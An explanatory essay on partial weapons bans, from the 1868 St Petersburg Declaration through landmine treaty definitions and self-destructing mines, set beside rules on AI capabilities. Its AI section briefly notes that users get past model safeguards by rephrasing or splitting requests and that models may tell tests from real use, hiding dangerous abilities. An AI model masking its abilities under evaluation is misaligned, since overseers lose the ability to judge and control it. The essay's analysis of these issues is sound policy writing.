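# Banning some variants of a technology while permitting others: weapons law and AI capability rules

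## How law bans one version of a technology and permits another

A partial ban forbids some variants of a technology and leaves the rest lawful. Weapons law contains many such bans. Treaties outlaw landmines that a person sets off but not those that a vehicle sets off, most cluster munitions but not a few guided types, and lasers built to blind but not lasers that measure range. Legislators and companies now write similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), forbidding certain abilities or uses of systems that otherwise stay legal.

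### The 400-gram line

The first formal agreement to prohibit a weapon in war was a partial ban. In 1868 delegates whom Russia had invited to St Petersburg signed the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. Their governments agreed that in wars with one another they would not use any projectile lighter than 400 grams that was "either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances". Explosive artillery shells, which weighed more, remained legal.

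According to the preamble, the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, disabling men is enough to achieve this, and weapons that uselessly worsen the suffering of disabled men go beyond it. An ordinary rifle bullet puts the man it hits out of the fight, so an explosion inside his body adds pain without any military gain. The same argument does not apply to a shell that bursts among a group, because it may disable several men at once.

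The 400-gram limit traces back to a bullet that Russian military authorities invented in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons. It exploded only on hitting a hard surface, according to the introduction in lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, but an 1867 version also exploded on hitting soft ones. The historian Keefer (2014) writes in *Explosive Missals* that Russian regulations allowed each soldier ten of the special rounds, but officials feared that soldiers would fire them at men and horses in the heat of battle.

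Russia wanted to keep its exploding bullet for use against wagons, so the negotiators considered banning only bullets sensitive enough to explode on soft targets, or issuing the cartridges to selected troops who would be responsible for firing them only at wagons. Keefer considers both ideas unrealistic. The delegates dropped them, banned all exploding bullets, and added a weight limit to keep artillery out of the ban. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of a study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the limit was 400 grams because the smallest artillery shell of the day weighed that much. Weight was therefore a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the harm a rule is about. The limit did not correspond to any change in the wounds, but anyone with scales could apply it.

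Strategic interests shaped the agreement as well as humanitarian feeling. Britain had a small army and strong industry, so its diplomats feared any general limit on military invention. They at first refused to attend, then agreed to discuss only the narrow ban. They also obtained a reciprocity clause, under which the ban applies only in wars between the parties and lapses once an outsider joins. Keefer takes this clause as evidence that strategy mattered more than mercy, since the Geneva Convention of 1864 had no such condition. That inference is a little hasty, because a government may sincerely object to a weapon and still refuse to face it without an equivalent. But the clause also left European armies free to fire exploding bullets at Asian and African opponents who had nothing comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the preamble.

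Armies departed from the 400-gram limit in the First World War, when they introduced exploding anti-aircraft bullets, and later introduced lighter grenades and exploding bullets for use against equipment. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck report that no state objected, and they conclude that practice changed the rule. They say customary law now forbids the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. The lawyer Ruys (2012), in *The XM25 Individual Airburst Weapon System*, cites an account of two expert meetings at which ICRC representatives and the other participants agreed that the 400-gram limit was obsolete. Several military manuals, including Canada's and Russia's, still include it.

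The newer line follows the harm more closely and is much harder to apply. Ruys describes the dispute over the Raufoss round, a Norwegian 12.7-millimetre bullet of about 43.5 grams that pierces, explodes and burns. Soldiers use it against lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, often firing it from sniper rifles. The ICRC fired it into blocks of glycerine soap and concluded that it would often detonate inside a person, and more often if the person wore body armour. Critics replied that the testers had fired from only 100 metres, which was not how armies meant to use it, and that the soap was denser than flesh. The United States complained that the ICRC's wording blurred the distinction between bullets designed to explode in people and bullets that merely turn out to do so. The ICRC urged producers to suspend production and export until they had adapted such projectiles. A 2001 conference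 of states "took note" of its report, and nothing further happened.

### Two general rules and one framework treaty

Most weapons bans rest on two general prohibitions in international humanitarian law, the body of law on the conduct of war. Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, quotes both from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which chiefly protects soldiers. Article 51 protects civilians by forbidding indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" and attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) traces these ideas to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its preamble condemns useless suffering and calls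 weakening the enemy's forces the only legitimate object of war, which implies that attacking civilians is illegitimate.

Both rules bind every state as customary law, in the ICRC's view. Neither lists specific weapons, so each government has to judge its own new weapons against them, and governments disagree about how much suffering is unnecessary or how much civilian harm is excessive. A treaty on a particular device settles that disagreement in advance, but only for the states that ratify it. Ruys points to an ambiguity in the general rule on superfluous injury. An English translation of the 1907 version used the phrase "calculated to" cause such injury, whereas the 1977 text has "of a nature to". The later wording focuses on the weapon's objective character rather than the user's intentions.

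Much of the detailed law is in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which covers weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", wording that echoes both general rules. The CCW is a framework treaty whose specific rules are in five protocols, each on its own type of weapon. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, describes all five in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays. Protocol II, which states strengthened in 1996, restricts mines and booby-traps. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, Protocol IV bans lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V requires states to deal with the explosives that a war leaves behind.

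Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter rule. Supporters of full bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated separate treaties outside the convention, the first in 1997 and the second in 2008.

### Two tiers, four bases

A law that bans some variants of a weapon can also regulate the variants it permits. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), by Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a two-tiered structure common in arms control. The upper tier prohibits the types and uses of a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the lower tier places limits and requirements on the rest. Bruun wrote for diplomats debating weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.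 The diplomats do not yet agree on how to divide the tiers. One proposal would put "fully" autonomous weapons in the upper tier and "partially" autonomous ones in the lower. Another would separate rules on development from rules on use.

Older treaties give examples of a lower tier. The amended mines protocol requires armies to mark, fence and clear certain minefields, and the laser protocol calls for training of armed forces. The St Petersburg Declaration had no lower tier, so it placed no restrictions on projectiles above 400 grams. The mine and cluster treaties separate banned variants from legal ones largely through their definitions. They completely prohibit the weapon "as defined", and a variant stays legal because the drafters wrote the definition to exclude it.

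What can a prohibition refer to? In a companion essay Bruun finds four bases in existing treaties:

- **Physical description**, as with mines that detection equipment cannot find.
- **Function**, as with devices that detonate at the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle.
- **Effect**, as with weapons that cause permanent blindness.
- **Use**, as with air-delivered incendiary attacks within a concentration of civilians.

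These bases overlap, and Bruun lists blinding lasers under both physical description and effect. But the choice of basis matters greatly for enforcement. An inspector can check a physical description in a warehouse. Checking a function means taking the mechanism apart or setting it off. Proving an effect requires test firings or medical evidence, which people can dispute, as they did with the soap blocks. A ban on a use leaves the weapon in the arsenal, and nobody can establish a breach until someone uses the weapon in the prohibited way.

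The delegates of 1868 had most of these options. They could have banned bullets that explode on soft surfaces, which would have been a rule about function, or allowed exploding bullets only against wagons, which would have been a rule about use. They chose a physical description because it was the one they thought would work. Over the next century, practice moved the rule towards effect and use.

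### Target class, discrimination, persistence, purpose

Within those bases, four considerations recur whenever negotiators have to say why one variant is worse than another.

Target class is the kind of person or object that a device is built to act on. It distinguishes anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines. Discrimination, as weapons lawyers use the word, is a device's ability to act on its intended targets and spare others. A mine built for tanks has a lawful target class but discriminates poorly if it may also go off under a bus. The exemption for a few guided cluster munitions rests largely on discrimination.

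The law can separate variants of a weapon by persistence, which is how long the weapon can do harm after its user has released it. Petrova notes that in 1907 states banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines deactivated within an hour, to protect merchant ships and fishermen. A drifting mine could still hit a trawler as easily as a warship during that hour, so the rule only limited how long the indiscriminate danger lasted.

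A purpose test depends on what someone designed, made or adapted a thing to do. The ban on blinding lasers works this way. It does not cover laser range-finders, which can also damage eyes but are not designed to. Bruun does not list purpose separately among the four bases, but it enters through phrases such as "designed to", attached to a function or an effect. Such phrases raise the question that divided the ICRC and the United States over the Raufoss round, which was whether the designer's aim or the actual result should decide.

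### What an AI rule applies to

In AI, the counterpart of the weapon is usually a model, a program that has learned its behaviour from examples rather than following instructions a programmer wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how this learning happens. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Developers of leading models repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of calculations is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some proposed rules use it as a proxy, much as the delegates at St Petersburg used grams.

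Training an AI model produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A general-purpose model can use the same weights to write code, summarise research and answer chemistry questions, and it has no separate chemistry component that someone could remove.

Most people never handle a model's weights directly. They use a system, meaning one or more models together with a chat window, web access and other software. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 was one of the models behind it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, which is called hosted access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

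The difference matters because of safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving help it is able to give. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, filter out harmful questions or answers, or open some functions only to customers whose identity it has checked. These measures may leave the underlying ability intact. Users still sometimes get forbidden output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so developers combine several safeguards in the hope that one catches what another misses. A developer that hosts the model can also watch for misuse and repair a safeguard that fails. Once the weights are public, outsiders can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

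Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. They set it tasks, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and score the results. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that has it may still fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little computing time or the wrong tools. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability. High scores on tidy tests, meanwhile, often overstate how useful a model is in practice. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, despite having the weights, the staff and a strong incentive to get a clear answer, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

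A legislator can regulate what a model is able to do or how people use it. A capability rule forbids anyone to build, release or possess a model that can do a certain thing, whatever its owner intends. It applies before any harm occurs, and enforcing it depends on evaluations. A use rule forbids people to do that thing with any model but leaves the model itself legal. Enforcing it depends on seeing what people do, which is feasible on a developer's servers but much less so on other people's computers. Safeguard rules fall somewhere between the two, because they allow a model to have the ability but require the developer to keep it out of users' reach.

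A law on AI hacking could ban the capability itself or only its criminal use. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. A company needs this ability to repair its programs, and a criminal needs it to break into them. Banning the capability would take it from both, while banning only criminal use would leave the criminal with a working copy.

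A single set of AI model weights may hold both a permitted ability and a forbidden one, separated only by safeguards. Weapons inspectors have rarely faced this problem. They can open a mine, see from its fuze whether a footstep or the weight of a vehicle sets it off, and classify it as legal or illegal. The Raufoss round came closer to the AI case because one cartridge had a lawful function and a possibly unlawful effect, and states never settled what to do about it. It is unclear what a rule that allows one AI ability and bans the other would apply to, or how anyone would check that a developer had obeyed it.

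## Landmines aimed at people and landmines aimed at vehicles

Landmine law classifies a mine mainly by what sets it off. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits mines that a person triggers but not those that a vehicle triggers. Its members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy the ones they own, except for a limited number kept for training and research. The treaty came about because members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on a total ban when they revised their mines protocol in 1996, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *CCW Amended Protocol II*.

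### Two definitions, one word apart

The treaty's ban applies only to devices that meet several conditions, the first of which is being a mine. The treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to lie in, on or near the ground or another surface and to explode when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near (Irish Treaty Series, 2000). This excludes shells, thrown grenades and anything that only an operator can set off.

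An anti-personnel mine must meet two further conditions, according to the treaty text published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS). It must be "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and it must be one that "will incapacitate, injure or kill one or more persons". The first condition covers tripwires and sensors as well as pressure plates, because the victim need not touch the mine. The second presumably excludes tripwire flares. Neither condition depends on the size of the charge, whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian, or how long the mine lasts, so the ban includes mines that self-destruct after a set time.

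Under the definition, a mine designed for a vehicle to detonate, "as opposed to a person", does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. Such a device protects the mine by exploding when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

The CCW protocol defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words, except that it must be "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The protocol also demands much less. According to UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), an army may still lay anti-personnel mines if detectors can find them. Unless the mines also switch themselves off, the army must put them in a marked, fenced and monitored area and clear them before it leaves. Because of the word "primarily", a government could argue that a mine that works against both tanks and infantry is primarily an anti-tank mine, and so escape even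 these limits.

In a 2003 statement, Norway explained why the treaty's drafters dropped the word "primarily". Some delegations at the Oslo negotiations wanted the two definitions to match, but Norway recalled "strong support" for leaving the word out, so that the ban would cover mines that function as anti-personnel mines as well as those whose main purpose is anti-personnel. The Red Cross reproduces the statement in *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a table of national positions.

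Austria had given the word "primarily" a narrower role. In its declaration on the 1996 protocol, which appears in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Austria interpreted the word as clarifying that anti-handling devices do not turn anti-vehicle mines into anti-personnel ones. The 1997 treaty has a separate sentence for that purpose, so its drafters could delete "primarily" and still keep the exemption that Austria thought the word protected. Britain later disagreed with Norway about how far the treaty reaches, but it accepted that the 1997 definition is broader than the 1996 one.

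### Anti-handling devices and the victim's intention

Anti-vehicle mines remain legal under the treaty, including those that will kill a soldier who tries to lift them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition that had pressed for the treaty, called this exemption "the major weakness in the treaty". The campaign feared that many of these mines would also explode under people who did not know they were there.

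The fullest account of how the negotiators dealt with that fear is Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, by Stephen Goose, deputy head of the campaign's delegation in Oslo. The draft treaty had borrowed the protocol's definition, under which an anti-handling device activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine. Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have widened the exemption to devices that react to any disturbance, including an accidental kick. Norway asked for "otherwise intentionally disturb" instead. Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the Organisation of African Unity) backed Norway. Sweden backed Britain, which gave way the next day.

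Supporters of Norway's word, "intentionally", said it would establish that an anti-vehicle mine that explodes from an innocent act is an anti-personnel mine, and therefore illegal. Australia later asked the full conference to recognise a consensus that the treaty prohibits anti-vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, and by Goose's account no delegation objected. Goose had a side in the argument, and a lack of objections is weak evidence of agreement. But the treaty does contain the word "intentionally", and its inclusion needs some explanation.

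It also makes the rule hard to apply, because a mechanism responds to movement, tilt or light and cannot detect why someone moved the mine. If a device explodes both when an engineer lifts the mine and when a farmer's hoe knocks it, the treaty appears to allow the first explosion and, on Norway's reading, to ban the weapon because of the second. Landmine Monitor's fact sheet left open whether anyone could build a device that explodes only when the mine is disturbed intentionally. Canada thought this was possible, and in 2001 it rejected the argument that unintentional disturbance could activate every anti-handling device.

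### A soldier's hand or a tripwire

The second kind of weapon that stays legal is one that an operator fires on command. The best-known example is the Claymore, a charge that stands above the ground and throws steel fragments in one direction. The treaty doesn't specifically exempt it, but a Claymore that only a soldier can fire falls outside the definition of a mine because nobody sets it off by being present. If the soldier connects it to a tripwire, it becomes an anti-personnel mine.

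Both versions of the Claymore have the same charge, and armies use them mainly against people. The law separates them by who triggers the explosion. An ICRC guide to the treaty similarly contrasts anti-personnel mines, which the victim activates, with most weapons, which someone has to aim and fire. An operator may misjudge the target or kill a civilian deliberately, but can also hold fire when a child walks past, whereas a tripwire sets off the charge no matter who trips it. Diplomats now argue over a similar human decision in weapons that select their own targets. The trigger also affects the danger left behind, because a passer-by will not set off a command-fired charge after its operator has gone, although the explosive remains dangerous.

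The 1996 protocol classes command-fired munitions as "other devices", along with those on timers. It restricts their use, especially in towns, but doesn't ban them. It also allows tripwire versions, such as a Claymore fired by a tripwire. If anti-personnel mines throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, an army may leave them unfenced for up to 72 hours, provided the unit that placed them stays close by and soldiers keep civilians out. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits tripwire Claymores entirely.

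A rule based on a mine's trigger is easy to state, but a soldier can change the trigger in the field. Some governments have responded by widening the rule or banning certain components. Canada's statute, as published by Department of Justice Canada, covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so its coverage does not depend on the manufacturer's intent. Belgium banned certain pressure-release and tension-release igniters as booby-traps, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005).

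### Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

Some anti-vehicle mines have fuzes so sensitive that a person walking by can detonate them. A tripwire fires the mine when something pulls it, and a breakwire when something snaps it. A tilt rod is a thin upright pole that fires the mine when a vehicle's underside pushes it over. On Croatia's TMRP-6 mine, a push of 1.3 to 1.7 kilograms on the rod is enough. The Delegation of Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines*, a 2003 paper for CCW experts using data from 19 states, found that a tripwire needs a pull of only one to four kilograms. It advised against tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods, and concluded that nobody could design a breakwire or tilt rod that a person would not, within reason, set off.

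Governments disagree about whether the treaty bans such mines. One reading looks at the effect, so a mine that a person easily sets off is an anti-personnel mine whatever its maker calls it. The other looks at the designer's purpose, so a mine meant for tanks stays an anti-tank mine even if it sometimes kills a pedestrian. The ICRC's 2006 table sorts the states that had spoken:

| Position in May 2006 | States |
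|---|---|
| The treaty covers mines with sensitive fuzes | Australia, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Croatia, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Kenya, Macedonia, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Switzerland, Yemen, Zambia |
| The designer's purpose decides, so the treaty does not cover them | Czech Republic, Denmark, France, United Kingdom |
| The CCW is the proper place to discuss them | Japan, Sweden |

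The ICRC, the ICBL and Human Rights Watch all hold the first view. Human Rights Watch's 2005 list adds Bolivia, Colombia, Mozambique and Peru to the states that share it. The table slightly overstates the support, since Croatia had only offered to discuss tilt rods. Most states that spoke took this view, but Human Rights Watch counted only 27 of 144 members that had expressed a view or described their practice. Human Rights Watch still listed Germany among the opponents in June 2005, but that November a German official wrote to the ICBL that the treaty prohibits anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident.

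The key word in the definition is "designed". France argued that international law defines a weapon by its design, and that defining it by its effects would be contrary to the law of armed conflict. Britain accepted that the treaty bans a mine if detonation by a person is "any part of the design purpose", and that renaming an anti-personnel mine does not exempt it. But it denied that "designed to" means the same as "capable of" or "function as". It said a capability test might cover every mine, and indeed every munition, because a person could set off almost any of them in some rare circumstance.

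The ICRC replied that "design" can refer to how a mine is built, whatever its maker intended. If a tilt rod tips when a leg touches it, that sensitivity is "the result of its design". The ICRC argued that if intention were the test, the treaty would prohibit killing a person with a small mine but permit it with a much larger one. New Zealand worried that governments could deploy extremely sensitive mines and defend them by saying they were meant for tanks.

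Britain's objection is a good argument against the word "capable", but the ICRC did not rely on that word. It wrote of mines that a person "easily" detonates, and its *Statement on Article 2* (2005) refers to mines "likely" to explode at a person's presence or touch. Those words exclude freak accidents, but the treaty does not specify how easy or likely detonation must be for a mine to be banned. The history that Norway described supports the ICRC's reading, as does the exemption for anti-vehicle mines, which mentions only anti-handling devices. Still, "designed" can be read as referring to a mine's purpose. Campaigners had also made their own case less clear, because the early Landmine Monitor fact sheet classed tripwires and tilt rods as anti-handling devices, whereas in 2003 the ICBL insisted that sensitive fuzes are not anti-handling devices.

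The two camps' practices converged more than their legal arguments did. A 2001 meeting of experts from 14 governments, convened by the ICRC, produced recommendations to stop using tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods on anti-vehicle mines and to set a minimum pressure for the rest. Britain and France, which held the purpose reading, nevertheless removed tilt rods from their inventories, and Britain told CCW members that all three triggers were unacceptable. Sweden, which wanted the CCW to handle the subject, ordered its forces not to take two types of mine out of storage without removing the tripwires. Hungary withdrew 400,000 mines with tilt rods from service, and Slovakia began destroying 8,954. By contrast, the Czech government did not regard a tripwire on an anti-vehicle mine as a violation, and a Czech company offered one for sale.

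A threshold of 150 kilograms has emerged for pressure fuzes. Canada said that no anti-vehicle mine should respond to less, and that a person's weight should not be able to approach that figure. Zambia wrote it into its 2003 law. The threshold is a proxy for the difference between a person and a vehicle, much as 400 grams stood for the difference between a bullet and a shell, and an inspector can test it with a press. But the pressure needed to set off a mine can fall below the threshold as the mine ages, even though its designer's purpose has not changed. Human Rights Watch, citing German campaigners, reports that the German army had to replace the detonators in its DM-21 mines because corrosion made them fire below their standard pressure of 180 kilograms.

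No binding international rule followed. The United States proposed a CCW protocol on anti-vehicle mines in December 2000, with several treaty members as co-sponsors, but a year later the conference could not agree on it and appointed a group of experts. According to a meeting report from the GICHD (2016), a demining centre in Geneva, there had been no specific international action on these mines despite various initiatives.

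### The first withdrawals

No member left the treaty for 25 years after it took effect in 1999. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that by late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Two members, Greece and Ukraine, had missed their deadlines by more than 15 years.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Their case rests on the fact that Russia never joined the treaty and has laid anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, while its neighbours had given theirs up. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines again. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, says Poland plans to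 buy nearly 15 million mines and Finland plans to produce one million from 2028, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

The five governments did not claim that their future mines would fall outside the definition, as a state exploiting the dispute over sensitive fuzes might have done. They could already lay anti-vehicle mines and fire Claymores on command, so they evidently thought the legal variants were not enough. The general rules against indiscriminate attacks still bind these governments.

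Critics disputed the military case. Raymond Johansen, the secretary general of Norwegian People's Aid, said that anti-personnel mines have very limited use in modern warfare and hit almost nobody but civilians. At the members' meeting in December 2025, Abramson writes, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns, while others denied that any military value could outweigh the harm. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called the final report's expression of "regret" too weak. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the five to rejoin quickly and praised Lebanon for deciding to join despite grave threats to its own security. These replies make a stronger case about harm to civilians than about military value. Johansen's claim about usefulness is an assertion by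 an opponent of the weapon, and the planned purchases show that several general staffs disagree.

In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation while at war, rather than withdrawing. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state in an armed conflict cannot complete a withdrawal. At their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to keep working within it. The United States, which never joined the treaty, had announced two deliveries of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Ukraine was still investigating reports that its forces had used such mines around Izium in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

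*Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty has 162 members now that five states have left and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined.

The same survey recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British demining charity. About 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known were civilians. But the total is a poor measure of the effect of the treaty's distinction between types of mine, because it also includes victims of anti-vehicle mines, improvised mines and unexploded shells and bombs.

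*Landmine Monitor 2025* attributed 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, about a quarter, to factory-made anti-personnel mines. Another 2,077 came from improvised mines that the victims set off. An ICRC (2019) paper explains that improvised mines can also meet the treaty's definition, which does not require a mine to be factory-made. But the armed groups that make many of them are not parties to the treaty.

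Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to the highest number since 2011. That is bad news for the ban, but just over half of all casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined it. The army and its opponents are both still laying mines in Myanmar, while the victims in Syria include people returning home to land contaminated by earlier fighting.

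## Landmines that stay live and landmines that switch themselves off

The Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines regardless of how long they stay live. The United States never joined the treaty, and its own rules depend on persistence instead. Its forces may not use mines that stay live indefinitely, but they may use mines that switch themselves off, even if a footstep can detonate them. The amended CCW mines protocol, which binds the United States, considers both a mine's target and how long it stays live. It allows short-lived anti-personnel mines under strict conditions and sets looser rules for anti-vehicle mines.

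### A timer and a battery

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) defines two features that automatically stop a mine from working. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine, in practice by exploding it with a timer. A self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential component, such as its battery, runs out permanently.

Self-destruction needs a working timer, power and a detonator, and if any of them fails, the explosive stays where it is. Self-deactivation only needs the battery to run down, which happens on its own. But a mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive, and anyone who finds it has to assume that it could go off. When self-destruction works, it gets rid of the explosive, but people nearby may not expect the blast.

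American scatterable mines, which aircraft drop or artillery fires, have both a self-destruct timer and a battery that runs down. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, quotes an Army manual on how they work. The mine comes to rest, arms itself and tests its circuits; about 0.5 per cent fail the test and blow up at once. The rest are set for a fixed period, usually four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and explode when 80 to 100 per cent of it has passed. A 15-day mine therefore goes off between day 12 and day 15. If the timer fails, the battery should be dead within 120 days.

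An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can fence the minefield instead of using mines that switch themselves off. An army that scatters them from a distance must use mines with both a self-destruct timer and a battery that runs down, disabling the mine if the timer fails. These mines may land on enemy ground, where the army cannot put up a fence, so the time limit has to replace the fence. The army also won't know exactly where each mine fell, and the protocol requires it to record only the estimated area, usually by its corner points, along with the number, type and timing of the mines. It must also warn civilians in advance, "unless circumstances do not permit".

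Scattered anti-vehicle mines need these features only "to the extent feasible", with no set percentages. In 2006 CCW negotiators discussed a firmer limit on these mines' active life, but the coordinator found that consensus was not possible and left the limit out of his first draft, according to the United Nations record.

### Ten thousand scattered mines

Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

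Suppose aircraft scatter 10,000 mines and all of them arm. The annex allows up to 1,000 to remain on day 30 and up to 10 to still work on day 120. If the timers fail as often as the annex allows, the batteries must disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000. The share still live on day 120 is the timer's failure rate multiplied by the battery's failure rate among the mines that remain, here 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so better timers would permit less reliable batteries. The annex sets no limit between those dates, so most of the 1,000 could stay live for nearly three more months. The 990 disabled mines would then still lie on the ground, full of explosive but without a working fuze.

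Neither percentage includes mines that never arm. In tests of the Gator, the main American air-dropped system, 99 per cent of the mines survived hitting the ground and 95 per cent of the surviving anti-personnel mines armed. At those rates, dropping 10,000 anti-personnel mines would leave 495 intact but unarmed, and the protocol's limits do not cover these. They are much less dangerous than live mines, but not always harmless. One anti-tank mine that had failed to explode when triggered later activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

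The Pentagon says its mines are far better than the protocol requires. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*, a statement from January 2020, puts the chance of a US mine being active after a "pre-determined period" at six in a million. That is one mine in about 167,000. Earlier official figures, all from the GAO report, are less consistent:

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Mines per 10,000 |
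|---|---|---|
| Protocol limit | Not self-destructed within 30 days | 1,000 |
| Protocol limit | Still working as mines after 120 days | 10 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | Fail to self-destruct as intended | 200 to 500 |
| Pentagon, 2002 | Fail to self-destruct | 1 |
| Pentagon, 2020 | Active after the set period | 0.06 |

The Pentagon's mine office told the GAO that it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years and that none remained live. This is good evidence that the mines can meet the protocol, but the test was too small to establish a failure rate as low as six in a million. When a test of *n* items produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence), which here is 45 in a million. Conditions are also harder on a battlefield than at a proving ground, and Army manuals warn that these mines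 become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces.

### What a contractor found in Kuwait

The largest combat use of these mines was in the 1991 Gulf War. US forces reported using 117,634 of them, nearly all Gators, whose dispensers release anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The GAO calculated that, at the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. But Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), a company that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

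The Department of Defense rejected the company's data, saying that CMS had misidentified munitions and confused the names of mine systems. One strong example was that CMS listed 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines, when US forces had fired only 432 in the whole war. The GAO answered that the department had offered no data of its own, and that a department project manager who visited the clearance operation had thought its methods and records thorough and accurate.

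The Pentagon's example makes the count less reliable, but it doesn't show that the claimed rate was right. Even without the artillery-fired mines, the count includes 1,046 Gators from a single sector. That is 0.9 per cent of all the Gators that US aircraft dropped in the whole war, or about 90 times the expected number. For the claimed rate to be right, either CMS was wrong about nearly all of them, or US forces used many thousands more mines than they recorded, as some of the Pentagon's own experts suggested.

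The Kuwait data are much less informative about the six-in-a-million figure, because a mine that fails to self-destruct may still have a flat battery. CMS did not establish how many of the mines it found could still work. Its staff treated them all as hazardous, and thought they had seen Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. Such an explosion does not count as functioning as a mine, but it could kill someone nearby.

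The protocol did not exist in 1991, but the mines might well have passed its first test. The 1,977 duds are 1.7 per cent of the total, and the protocol permits 10 per cent. Clearance teams would have had to find almost 9,800 more duds elsewhere in Kuwait and Iraq for the mines to exceed that limit, and the GAO had no figures for those areas.

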